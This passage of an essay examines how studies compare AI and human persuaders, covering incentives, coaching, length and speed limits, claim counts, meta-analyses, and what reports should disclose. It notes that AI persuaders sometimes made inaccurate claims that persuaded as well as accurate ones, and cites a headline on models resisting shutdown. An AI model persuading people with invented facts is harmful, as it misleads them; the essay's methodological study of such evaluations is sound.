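Improving the AI between rounds creates a similar imbalance. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (2023) measured in two phases how helpful people found weight-loss messages. The AI's messages scored about half a standard deviation higher in the second phase than in the first, while the human messages scored about the same. The humans' lead shrank to 0.15 standard deviations. Helpfulness isn't the same as persuasion, but the study shows how much a contest's result can depend on which round of AI messages researchers use. Researchers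 who revise the AI's messages after a first test should let the human writers revise theirs too.

The simplest way to equalize selection is to give both sides the same number of attempts. In the earlier example, an AI with a win rate of 82% against random human replies beat the best of ten only 42% of the time. If the AI also gets ten attempts and someone can identify each side's best, the AI wins about 94% of the time. Its average lead is unchanged, but luck matters less because neither side enters a poor reply.

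However, equal numbers of attempts don't always favour the side with the higher average. Selection gains more when attempts vary more, and AI messages may be more alike than human ones, as Veselovsky and colleagues found for AI-assisted summaries. Suppose that human messages shift opinion by 5 points on average with a spread of 3, while AI messages average 8 points with a spread of 1:

| Attempts per side (invented data) | Best human message | Best AI message | AI advantage |
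|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 pp | 8.0 pp | +3.0 pp |
| 10 | 9.6 pp | 9.5 pp | −0.1 pp |
| 100 | 12.5 pp | 10.5 pp | −2.0 pp |

The AI wins clearly when each side gets one attempt, ties when each gets ten and loses when each gets a hundred. A human spread of 3 points may be unrealistically large, and the table assumes that researchers can always identify the best message. But the table still shows why a study should report how much messages vary on each side as well as their averages. Using the same prompt for every AI message could also make the AI's spread artificially small.

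A fair objection to giving both sides the same number of drafts is that it ignores the AI's low cost. A campaign can generate a hundred AI drafts for less than it pays a copywriter to write one. Whether the AI should be limited to ten depends on how the campaign would find the best draft. Testing costs the same per reader whoever wrote the text, and adding drafts leaves fewer readers to test each one.

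Suppose a campaign can afford 1,000 test readers, whose answers vary by 20 points, and AI drafts differ by 2 points in true effect. Testing ten drafts on 100 readers each gains about 2.2 points over a random draft. Testing a hundred drafts on ten readers each gains only about 1.5 points, because with so few readers per draft, the winner is more likely to be a lucky draft than a good one. Writing drafts cheaply would be a much larger advantage if the campaign could accurately predict persuasiveness without readers. Experienced political practitioners can't supply those predictions, since they did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would work.

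## Matching effort, message length and speed

Even when both sides get the same number of attempts, those attempts can differ in effort, length and speed. A crowdworker on a flat fee and a debater with days of paid preparation put very different amounts of work into a message, and an AI can write five times as much as either without a noticeable delay. Researchers have tried to reduce these differences by paying and coaching the humans and by slowing down the AI.

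### Paying people to persuade

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI would still persuade people better than humans who had a financial reason to try. In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 US participants from Prolific and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions: 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question with a human persuader, and 354 discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer.

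Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive humans and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each received another £10, so the quiz takers had a reason to resist bad advice.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Someone who ignored the persuader would still choose that answer about half the time, because persuaders were randomly assigned an answer to argue for. Measured from that 50% baseline, human persuaders had about 57% of Claude's effect. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for correct ones (88.6% against 85.1%), possibly because people working alone already got 70% of the questions right.

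The experiment had no group of human persuaders without a bonus, so it can't show what the bonus achieved. The bonus may have made people try much harder, or they may have tried just as hard for the £5. People offered this bonus still didn't catch up with Claude, but that doesn't show how much of the AI's lead in other studies comes from poorly motivated humans, which we'd need to know to correct those studies. With a further 354 persuaders on flat pay, the experiment would have measured the effect of the bonus to within about 3 points.

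The bonus was also fairly small. The total prize money for persuaders was £500, an average of £1.41 each. A persuader's rank depended on ten answers from a single partner, so someone who argued well could still win nothing if that partner was stubborn.

Hackenburg and colleagues copied this pay scheme for their random laypeople, the weakest human group in the 2026 study. The quiz experiment's "incentivized humans" therefore had much the same incentive as that group. A reader who saw only the labels would probably assume the quiz persuaders were the tougher opponents.

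The number of questions also affected the measured AI advantage. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its compliance rate fell by about a point with each further question while the humans' rate stayed level, so its lead was only about 4 points by the tenth question. A one-question quiz would have shown a much larger advantage than the full quiz did. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude's advice after noticing that it had misled them.

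### Coaching the debaters

If the humans lose because they are unprepared, more preparation should help. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the 56 elite debaters and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations. They could also see how far each conversation had moved the persuadee and ask what the AI would have said at any point in it.

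The debaters used the tool in two four-hour sessions, which brought their paid preparation to about 16 hours. They then argued about the same issues again for the same prizes.

Coaching lengthened the debaters' messages by about ten words (19%) and led them to make about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%). But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (pp), which was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to +2.5). The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7).

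Before coaching, the lead was 6.0 pp. This is larger than the 4.6 pp in the study's main results because the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment here. The direct estimate of the debaters' improvement from coaching is about half the 1.9 points that subtracting 4.1 from 6.0 would suggest.

Even the 1.0-point gain might not come from coaching. The debaters had already held about 20 conversations each in the first experiment, and the 13 who didn't return may have been less keen or less able. No debaters came back without coaching, so we can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. A small real benefit is still quite plausible, since the interval includes gains of up to 2.5 points.

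Eight hours is also a short time to change how somebody argues. The debaters averaged 8.9 years of competitive experience, and some of their habits may be hard to drop in two sessions. The experiment is good evidence that a short course won't bring experts level with the AI, but it provides little evidence of what a year of regular feedback could do.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI's replies in some conversations to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies in the first experiment. In ordinary conversations, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

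| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Turns | Words per conversation (approx.) | Gap to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | 280 | −4.1 pp |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | 350 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | 1,900 | 0 |

The words per conversation are the product of the two averages, so they are rough estimates. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

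The researchers could delay the AI's replies precisely, but controlling their length was harder. When they asked the models to write about 51 words, some regularly wrote more and others less. They therefore gave each model a new target every day:

$$\text{new target} = \frac{E - pM}{1-p}$$

*E* is the average length the researchers wanted by the end, *p* is the share of the sample they had already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far.

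Suppose *E* is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model writes exactly 45 words from then on, its final average will be 51. But if it averages 50 words over the next 40% of the sample, its overall average will be 55 with a fifth of the sample left, and the target will drop to 35 words.

This method matches the average length over the whole experiment, but it doesn't make the AI's individual replies resemble a debater's. A model that keeps exceeding its target will get noticeably tighter instructions towards the end. The method also can't fully correct a model that ignores its target until the last day, which may be why the final average was 55 words.

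The researchers matched individual replies but not whole conversations. The restricted AI's conversations had more turns, so it wrote about a quarter more words in total than the coached debaters. The researchers couldn't easily have prevented this, because persuadees could leave any time after the second turn. If people stay longer because they find the AI more interesting, the extra turns are arguably part of its skill.

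The experiment changed length and speed together, so we don't know which mattered more. Perhaps the AI needs long replies to make its case, or people lose interest while they wait a minute and a half for each answer. Two more conditions would settle this, one with long, delayed replies and one with short, instant ones.

The restricted AI tied with the strongest human group in the study, debaters who had prepared for two working days, so the tie doesn't show that AI only matches humans in general at equal length. The AI's effect was about 9.7 percentage points, roughly twice that of the random laypeople. The laypeople took part in a different experiment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI would still comfortably beat a typical crowdworker while writing at a debater's pace.

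### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI wins because it gives people more information. They measured this by counting the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a number they call claim density. A statement such as "the policy would cost £2 billion a year" counts as a claim, but "we should care about each other" doesn't. An automated system extracted the claims and checked them against the web.

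The idea came from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the earlier study that had supplied the AI's strategy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective strategy, providing facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling, moral appeals and other strategies did less well. The fact-based instruction also produced the most claims, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions.

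In the 2026 study, restricting the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. Persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (*R*² = 0.89). Once the researchers adjusted for claims, the unrestricted AI's remaining advantage over humans was 0.9 pp (interval −1.1 to +3.0), which could easily be due to chance.

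An *R*² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it seems because it describes only 13 averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between conversations, which vary by about 20 points, and leaves averages that vary by only 3 or 4. Claims could therefore explain nearly all of the variation between groups but only about 2% or 3% of the variation between conversations.

The human groups also differed in training, pay and preparation. Any of these could make a group more persuasive and also increase the number of claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues report a separate *R*² of 0.89 for the human groups, but with only four human groups in this analysis, that correlation narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

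Random assignment solves part of this problem. Chance decided which persuadees met the restricted AI, so its lower persuasiveness was due to the restrictions. But the restrictions reduced claims, words and speed at once, and made the AI seem more human (its rating rose by 7.5 points). The experiment therefore shows that the restrictions together reduce persuasion, but not that the missing claims are responsible. The fact-based instruction in the earlier study has the same weakness, because it may also have changed the AI's tone or the structure of its arguments.

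When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that longer text is more persuasive whatever it contains. But the result is a correlation, and persuaders who make many claims may also be better at choosing them.

The coached debaters fit the theory less well. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies about 4.6 claims per conversation after coaching. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If every doubling of claims added the same amount of persuasion, the fall from 37 claims to 12 would imply about 2.6 points per doubling. The restricted AI should then have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, but the interval for their difference goes no higher than 1.6 points.

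The debaters must have had some advantage that offset their fewer claims. They may have picked more relevant facts or responded better to what the persuadee had just said. Alternatively, the AI may have put too many facts into its short replies, since it made roughly twice as many claims per word as it did without the restrictions. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the restricted AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although this difference narrowly missed significance.

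By the same calculation, coaching should have made the debaters about 1.6 points more persuasive. The estimated gain was 1.0 points, with an interval that includes 1.6, so the result is compatible with the theory.

The quiz experiment gives mixed evidence on message length. Although Claude was told to be very concise, it wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. In a follow-up without new human persuaders, DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words per question, but its overall lead over the humans on comparable questions was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues found that words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", explained part of Claude's lead better than length did. But in the 2026 study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so confident language is unlikely to be the general explanation.

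If claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about what's on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. A direct test would keep length and speed constant and randomly vary how many claims the AI makes, for example by having it use 55 words either to develop one fact or to mention four.

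### Is it fair to limit the AI?

The case for equal length is that it shows what each side does with the same space. If an AI needs 1,900 words to beat someone who wrote 280, its win doesn't show that it has better arguments or understands people better. Equal length is also realistic where the medium limits length, as text messages and some social networks do.

The case against matching is that nobody who uses an AI persuader has to slow it down or shorten its messages. A campaign gets long, instant replies by default, and they are a large part of why it might choose an AI over volunteers. If an AI limited to 55 words ties with humans, we learn something about how they compare under that limit, but not which would persuade more people in a real campaign.

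Both comparisons are useful, but for different questions, and most of the disagreement comes from confusing those questions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, calls the 2026 results "definitive". That's reasonable if the question is whether today's AI beats these humans in an unrestricted text chat. It would be wrong as a claim that AI makes better use of each word, because the coached debaters matched it on that.

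Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* attributes the AI's lead largely to its speed and range of knowledge, and expects AI to become more persuasive because both keep improving. Further gains in speed seem unlikely to help, because the AI already replies in under a second and a typical reader needs over a minute to read 294 words. Choosing better facts could still make the AI more persuasive.

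The restrictions may also have been unfair to the AI. Researchers had selected its fact-based strategy in conversations without a tight word limit. With only 55 words per reply, a question or a short story might have worked better. The human persuaders could choose whatever approach suited the format. An AI with instructions designed for short replies might therefore have beaten the coached debaters, so the 0.0 pp difference is best read as a result for one strategy.

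We could also match the two sides by having the humans write more, but the conversations would take too long. The debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. At that rate, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes, and a conversation of six or seven turns would last about an hour. Few persuadees would wait that long. It would be more realistic to speed the humans up with a team of writers or a library of prepared answers.

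Accuracy further complicates the comparison because a careful human takes time to check a figure before using it, while an AI can produce a plausible one immediately. In the earlier study, the fact-based instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate.

False claims didn't seem to hurt the persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the persuadee's suspicion that they had lied or made things up. A contest without an accuracy rule therefore favours whichever side is less careful about accuracy. Psychologist Tom Stafford, whom Techdirt cites, considers it good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade people, but this is less reassuring if invented facts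 work about as well.

### What the interface and the medium leave out

The platform also banned pasting, which limited the humans but would not affect an AI. After hours of research, the debaters had to retype every statistic from their notes, whereas volunteers who text voters for a campaign can often send prepared answers.

Persuaders could not type while they waited, so they lost time that people often use in an ordinary chat to start on their next point. Strict turn-taking also prevented them from adding an afterthought or correcting a misunderstanding before the persuadee answered.

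Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these features may have slowed the humans down. Nobody has measured by how much, but it could matter a good deal if throughput drives persuasion. For example, if prepared paragraphs had doubled the number of claims the debaters made, then at roughly 2.6 points per doubling, over half of the AI's 4.1-point lead would disappear. But the claims would also have had to fit the conversation, which is harder with text written in advance.

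Fatigue probably didn't handicap the human persuaders. They often held several conversations in a row but didn't become less effective as they went on.

Text favours a fast writer. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, while people speak at around 150. An AI on the phone has to speak at a pace its listener can follow, so it would lose most of its speed advantage. The humans would also regain the vocal and visual cues that canvassers normally rely on.

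Humans still might not win a spoken contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and skilled, non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. An AI might also be better at recalling a relevant fact. But the restricted AI's tie with the debaters suggests that a spoken contest could be much closer, so the 4-point lead may not carry over.

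The contest also paired strangers, who lacked a friend's knowledge of which arguments would annoy the other person. Preparation, coaching and money can't supply that knowledge.

The AI probably benefited because the persuadees had agreed to take part in a paid study. Someone who gets an unexpected political message on the bus may not read 294 words, let alone six more replies of the same length. If long replies work only on people who are willing to read them, the AI's lead outside a paid study may be closer to the restricted version's lead.

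### Equal word counts in written messages

Length is much easier to match when each side writes a single message. Anthropic's human writers and models wrote to the same length, as did the political consultants and GPT-4. The reader doesn't see how long the text took to write, so writing speed no longer has a direct effect.

The benefit of writing more also shrinks as the text gets longer. In their earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o and others hold a conversation with the model. The message moved people by 6.1 pp, about two-thirds of the roughly 9.0 pp effect of the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The additional text and the chance to respond to the reader do help, but the first 200 words seem to account for much of the effect.

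But texts with the same word count can take very different amounts of effort to write. A 200-word appeal can be ten minutes' typing or a month's work by an agency, and a word limit allows both. This matters most for short messages, because nearly all the effort of writing an eight-word slogan goes into choosing the words rather than typing them.

Drafting time is hard to equalize fairly because an AI writes so much faster than a person. In ten minutes, a person can write one decent message, while an AI can write hundreds for someone to choose from. Giving both sides ten minutes would therefore strongly favor the AI. Giving the human a week might be fairer, but few studies can pay for it, and many writers would probably leave most of that time unused.

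The rules on research tools can favor either side. A writer with a web browser can find a figure published that morning, which a model without internet access can't do. Without a browser, the writer has to rely on memory, while the model can draw on a vast amount of text from its training. Banning AI tools, as in the contest over charity appeals, sensibly keeps human and AI writing separate, though many professionals now use such tools in their normal work.

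Revision may be the largest difference. Professional writers usually cut and reorganize a first draft, and often ask a colleague what doesn't make sense. In a typical online experiment, people submit whatever they have when they reach the required length. The AI's text may also be a first draft, but it normally has complete sentences and a clear structure, so limiting each side to one draft puts the human at a disadvantage. Some newer models also work through a problem at length before they answer, and a limit on the final text doesn't restrict that hidden drafting.

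Researchers could measure how much these conditions matter by assigning writers to them at random. One group could have 15 minutes and no internet access, another could have a day and a browser, and a third could also revise after comments from test readers. All three groups would write 200 words for the same hourly pay. If the third group's messages were 3 points more persuasive than the first group's, researchers could infer very little from an AI's 2-point lead over hurried writers about how the AI compares with a professional's finished work.

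## What a fair baseline should be

The human comparison group in an AI persuasion contest should depend on the question the contest is meant to answer, so no single combination of persuaders, pay and word limits is fair for every contest. A charity deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot compares with its own canvassers, even if other people would be harder to beat. A developer that claims "superhuman" persuasion needs to test its model against the toughest human opponents it can find.

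### Replacing the people who persuade now

An organization considering AI should compare it with the people or texts it already uses, under their normal working conditions. Volunteers who usually paste prepared answers should be free to paste them in the test, and copywriters who usually get a week for a leaflet should get a week.

Comparing the AI with an organization's existing messages may give it an easy win, since those messages can be weak, as some of the official vaccine posts probably were. But a charity with mediocre appeals benefits from better ones even if the country's best fundraisers could write stronger ones. A more serious problem is that this comparison doesn't show whether the charity would do better by spending the same money on its current staff. A fair test would therefore include a third group, made up of current staff given extra training or better material that costs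 as much as the AI.

For some conversations, the alternative to the AI isn't a human at all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the net impact of AI persuasion depends on how often it displaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Let *A* be the AI's persuasive effect, *H* the human effect, and *s* the share of AI conversations that a human would otherwise have held:

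$$\text{net gain per AI conversation} = A - sH$$

Suppose the AI moves people by 13 points and canvassers move them by 7, roughly as in the 2026 policy experiments. If every AI conversation replaces a canvasser's, the gain is 6 points. If only three in ten replace one, the average gain is 10.9 points. A campaign that uses the AI only for voters its canvassers had no time to contact gains the full 13 points, so it should compare the AI with a control group.

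### Claiming superhuman skill

To show that AI is more persuasive than the best humans, a study needs opponents who have shown that they can change minds and who have enough money, practice and preparation to do it well. It also needs an estimate of how much individuals vary, because a group's average is weak evidence of how persuasive its strongest member is.

Critics can always reply that a more persuasive person did not take part, and no experiment can rule that out. But researchers can limit the claim to a defined group and estimate the chance that another member of that group would beat the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues put that chance below 0.1%, but the figure depends heavily on the spread of ability. If the spread among the tournament-selected laypeople were 3 points instead of about 2, the chance for their group would be about 1% (roughly one in eighty).

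The claim should also name the issues and the audience. In the first two experiments, the AI's advantage over all the human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten policy issues. It was 8.7 points among persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Among persuadees who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the human group. A study that recruited mostly sceptics could therefore report a much larger lead over the same debaters than one that recruited mostly sympathizers.

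Developers can be loose when they compare their models with elite humans, as OpenAI was under its former risk category for persuasion. In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk as "Medium", one level below "High". Its summary compared o1 with "top human writers", although no such group had taken part in the tests.

OpenAI had still not tested a model against top writers when it stopped tracking the category in 2025. To do so, it would have had to recruit writers with a record of changing minds, give them the same posts as the model, and report how many outperformed it.

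### Assessing misuse

An assessment of misuse should compare the model with what a malicious actor could already obtain, such as paid writers, stolen propaganda or an older chatbot. Debate champions are mostly irrelevant because few scammers could hire one. A model that is no more persuasive than a professional could still be dangerous if it lets one person hold thousands of conversations at once.

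Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes roughly this approach. In September 2025, it announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold above which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer took no precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, sets the threshold at an ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

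The human baseline depends on the word "additional", which a footnote defines, for all the misuse levels, as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". The comparison is therefore between what people could do with the model and what they could do with every other resource, including human writers, but no generative AI. An AI could beat every debater in the 2026 study and still fall below the threshold if its persuasion wouldn't cause severe harm.

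The framework describes this level as exploratory and gives no effect size or human group for it. However, Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on people. A representative told Axios that the company's new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers randomly assigned participants to a non-AI baseline or to an AI with or without explicit instructions to steer them. This design fits the footnote well, but a non-AI condition doesn't have to include a human persuader. A lead over such a condition shows what the AI adds, which may differ from its lead over a person.

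Google uses another comparison when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold. It considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, because one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. Suppose a propagandist's writers shift opinion by 5 points, a free chatbot shifts it by 10 and a new model by 11. The new model adds 6 points compared with a world without generative AI, but only 1 compared with the free chatbot.

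The weakness of a baseline that includes existing AI is that it rises with every release. Ten models in a row could each add one point, and each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Developers can address this by also reporting a comparison against a baseline without generative AI. That comparison shows the total change, while the one with existing models shows what a single release adds. But the baseline without AI will become harder to measure as more writers routinely use AI, so researchers may eventually have to rely on texts from before ChatGPT.

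The AI also needs realistic preparation in a misuse test. Google acknowledges that other actors may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. A fair test would let the testers try several strategies and models, as a determined propagandist would, and then measure how well their chosen combination persuades new participants.

### Measuring rhetorical skill

A contest to test whether an AI chooses better words than a person should hold both to the same length and give them the same time. These limits are meant to remove the AI's advantage in speed, though a common objection is that speed is what makes AI useful. The result is misleading only if someone uses it to predict what an unrestricted chatbot would do.

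Researchers should also apply the same accuracy rule to both sides, since false claims may persuade people too. In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims explained less of the variation in persuasive effect than the total number of claims (75% against 89%). Those figures are based on averages for only a few groups, so the gap may not mean much. Fact-checking every message before the persuadee sees it would be slow in a live conversation but practical for written messages.

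### Why a pooled average can mislead

A meta-analysis usually helps when single studies conflict, but it combines their baselines along with their results. Hölbling and colleagues recorded each study's AI model, conversation format, subject, message length and outcome, and whether its participants came from the general population or were "educated". Their list of variables doesn't include the kind of human the AI competed against.

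The twelve estimates compare AI with very different opponents. Five use ordinary people from online platforms, including the lay debaters and the quiz persuaders. Two use official vaccine posts and one uses foreign propaganda. The remaining four come from a study of health stories and a study of political chatbots.

An average over such a mixture depends on how many studies used each kind of opponent. Suppose an AI leads lay writers by 3 points and trails the best selected messages by 1. Its average lead is 2 points over nine comparisons with lay writers and three with selected messages, but zero if those counts are swapped, even though neither the AI nor the humans have changed.

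The average is also a poor predictor of what the next study will find. By a rough estimate from the published figures, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a new study's true result could easily be anywhere from a 6-point human lead to a 7-point AI lead.

Adjusting for the recorded differences doesn't solve the problem, because the type of human opponent varies along with them. All the estimates from vaccine posts and propaganda involve GPT-3 writing a single message, while the lay debaters and quiz persuaders faced newer models in conversations. In the combined analysis, single messages do worse than conversations by 0.49 standard deviations, but some of that difference may come from the human opponents.

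The same analysis estimates that, relative to humans, GPT-3 models were 0.22 standard deviations *more* persuasive than GPT-4 models. This probably reflects other differences between the studies rather than a real advantage for GPT-3, since the analysis estimates five effects from only twelve data points.

This makes it risky to use the meta-analysis to explain later results. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026), Tadepalli suggests that the meta-analysis shows why the newest studies, which use frontier models in live conversation, find AI pulling ahead. The combined analysis does favour conversation, but its estimates for the AI models don't favour newer ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are much better evidence that recent models have pulled ahead.

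Future meta-analyses could report separate averages for lay persuaders, professionals and people selected for their results. This would require more studies, some of which already exist. Eleven studies met Hölbling and colleagues' design criteria, but the researchers dropped four that lacked the necessary statistics because they couldn't get enough information from the authors.

### When people don't have to listen

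All of these baselines assume that somebody is willing to read or reply. Tadepalli argues that in practice AI persuasion fails at getting people's attention. Participants in experiments volunteer theirs, while a canvasser has to win it from someone who would rather close the door. If getting attention is the hard part, being more persuasive afterwards may matter very little.

Tadepalli's evidence comes partly from the 2026 US midterm elections. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it. Republicans still did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used a chatbot to text voters reported that only 1.7% responded.

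The advertising figures are weak evidence about the experiments. A campaign can use AI to produce an ordinary advert more cheaply without the AI persuading anyone in conversation. Election results also have many causes, and we don't know how the Republicans would have done without the adverts.

The response rate is more relevant, and its effect is easy to estimate:

$$\text{effect per person contacted} = \text{response rate} \times \text{effect on those who respond}$$

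In the contest against canvassers, the AI moved people by 12.8 points. If 1.7% of the voters on the list respond and the AI moves them by the same amount, the average voter on the list moves by about 0.2 points. The AI's lead over canvassers with the same response rate would be only 0.1 points. Nobody could detect an effect that small in an election result, especially in a race where the polls were off by four points. The AI could therefore have a large advantage among people who engage, even though there is no evidence of mass persuasion.

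The calculation probably favors the AI, since someone who answers a campaign's text may send one reply and leave. But 10% to 20% of those who responded reportedly stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than the median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments.

The chatbot's 1.7% reply rate also needs a human comparison group. If volunteers texting the same list got replies from 1% of voters, the chatbot did well. But if they got replies from more than about 3.2%, their total effect would exceed the AI's, even though each conversation shifted opinions by only 6.9 points. Tadepalli doesn't give a reply rate for volunteers, so his example can't show whether the campaign would have done better with people.

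Foreign influence operations raise a similar problem. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those operations failed to find an audience, but it doesn't show whether their messages would have persuaded people who read them.

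Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the objection. They note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, and that account verification can prevent an AI from reaching its targets. Their results describe what happens once a conversation starts. Tadepalli is right that we can't apply them directly to elections, but his evidence doesn't justify a flat "no" to whether persuasion in studies translates into the real world.

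A fair test of an AI campaign would randomly assign everyone on a contact list to a chatbot, a volunteer or no contact, and then survey all of them, including those who never replied. But detecting a 0.1-point difference would take more than 600,000 voters per group if answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points.

A cheaper design would send everyone the same opening message, then randomly assign an AI or a human to each person who replies. With 200,000 messages and a 1.7% response rate, each side would get 1,700 conversations, enough to detect a lead of about 2 points if everyone completed the final survey. A second test could measure reach separately from persuasion by comparing how many people reply to opening messages written by each side.

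### What a study should report

Readers need to know what the baseline was to judge whether it fits their own question. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites Wei and colleagues (2025) on the problem of reports that claim "above human average" scores without clearly defining the humans' expertise. A persuasion contest that reports only that AI beat "experts" has the same problem.

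The standard's rules for human baselines would work almost unchanged for persuasion. Under those rules, a report with a human baseline should describe who the people were and how the testers recruited them, give their performance statistics and any differences between their test and the AI's, and explain how the testers drew out their best performance. A report without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another comparison.

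Tedeschi and colleagues, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, show why it matters when humans and AI systems take different tests. On one task in the SuperGLUE benchmark, humans answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set that the AI systems answered. The human score was sometimes an average over individuals and sometimes a majority vote, which is closer to the performance of a team. A persuasion contest would have similar problems if it gave the humans harder issues or a more sceptical audience, or compared one side's best message with the other side's average.

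Developers often leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

For a persuasion contest, a short checklist would cover most of what a reader needs:

1. Who were the persuaders, how many were there, and what showed that they could persuade?
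2. What pay, preparation, time and tools did each side have?
3. Did both sides face the same issues, audience and outcome measure?
4. How large was each side's effect relative to a control group?
5. How much did individual persuaders or texts vary?
6. Could the audience ignore the persuader, and did the study count those who did?

The table applies the first five questions to four contests. The sixth has the same answer for all four, because their audiences had agreed to take part.

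| | Lay debates (Salvi and colleagues) | Consultants (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues) | Forum replies (OpenAI) | 2026 policy contests (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | Unselected crowdworkers | Eight consultants, all Democrats, chosen by profession | "Persuasive" replies; number of authors not given | 19 to 132 people per group; one group chosen by results |
| Conditions | About $3.15 each; ten timed minutes | Under 200 words; nearly the same instructions as GPT-4 | Ordinary forum posts; effort unknown | Pay, notice, research and practice listed for each group |
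| Same test | Yes, change in agreement | Yes, support for the statement | Yes, but ratings of persuasiveness | Yes, change in agreement; length and speed usually differed |
| Control group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual variation | One debate each, too few to estimate | Three texts per position, too few for a good estimate | Not given | About 0.7 pp within a group, but uncertain |
| Best suited to | Comparing AI with the average platform member | Replacing these consultants on left-leaning messages | Comparing AI with a typical persuasive reply | Comparing AI with these groups in text chats |

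A gap in the table matters more when the study's claim depends on the missing information. OpenAI needed to know how its human writers varied because it drew a conclusion about the top ones. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average crowdworker, so they didn't need to know how individual debaters varied.

The checklist also adds little to a study's cost, since researchers know most of the answers before the first participant arrives. Measuring individual variation is expensive, but researchers who can't afford it can still compare averages, as long as they don't draw conclusions about the best humans.
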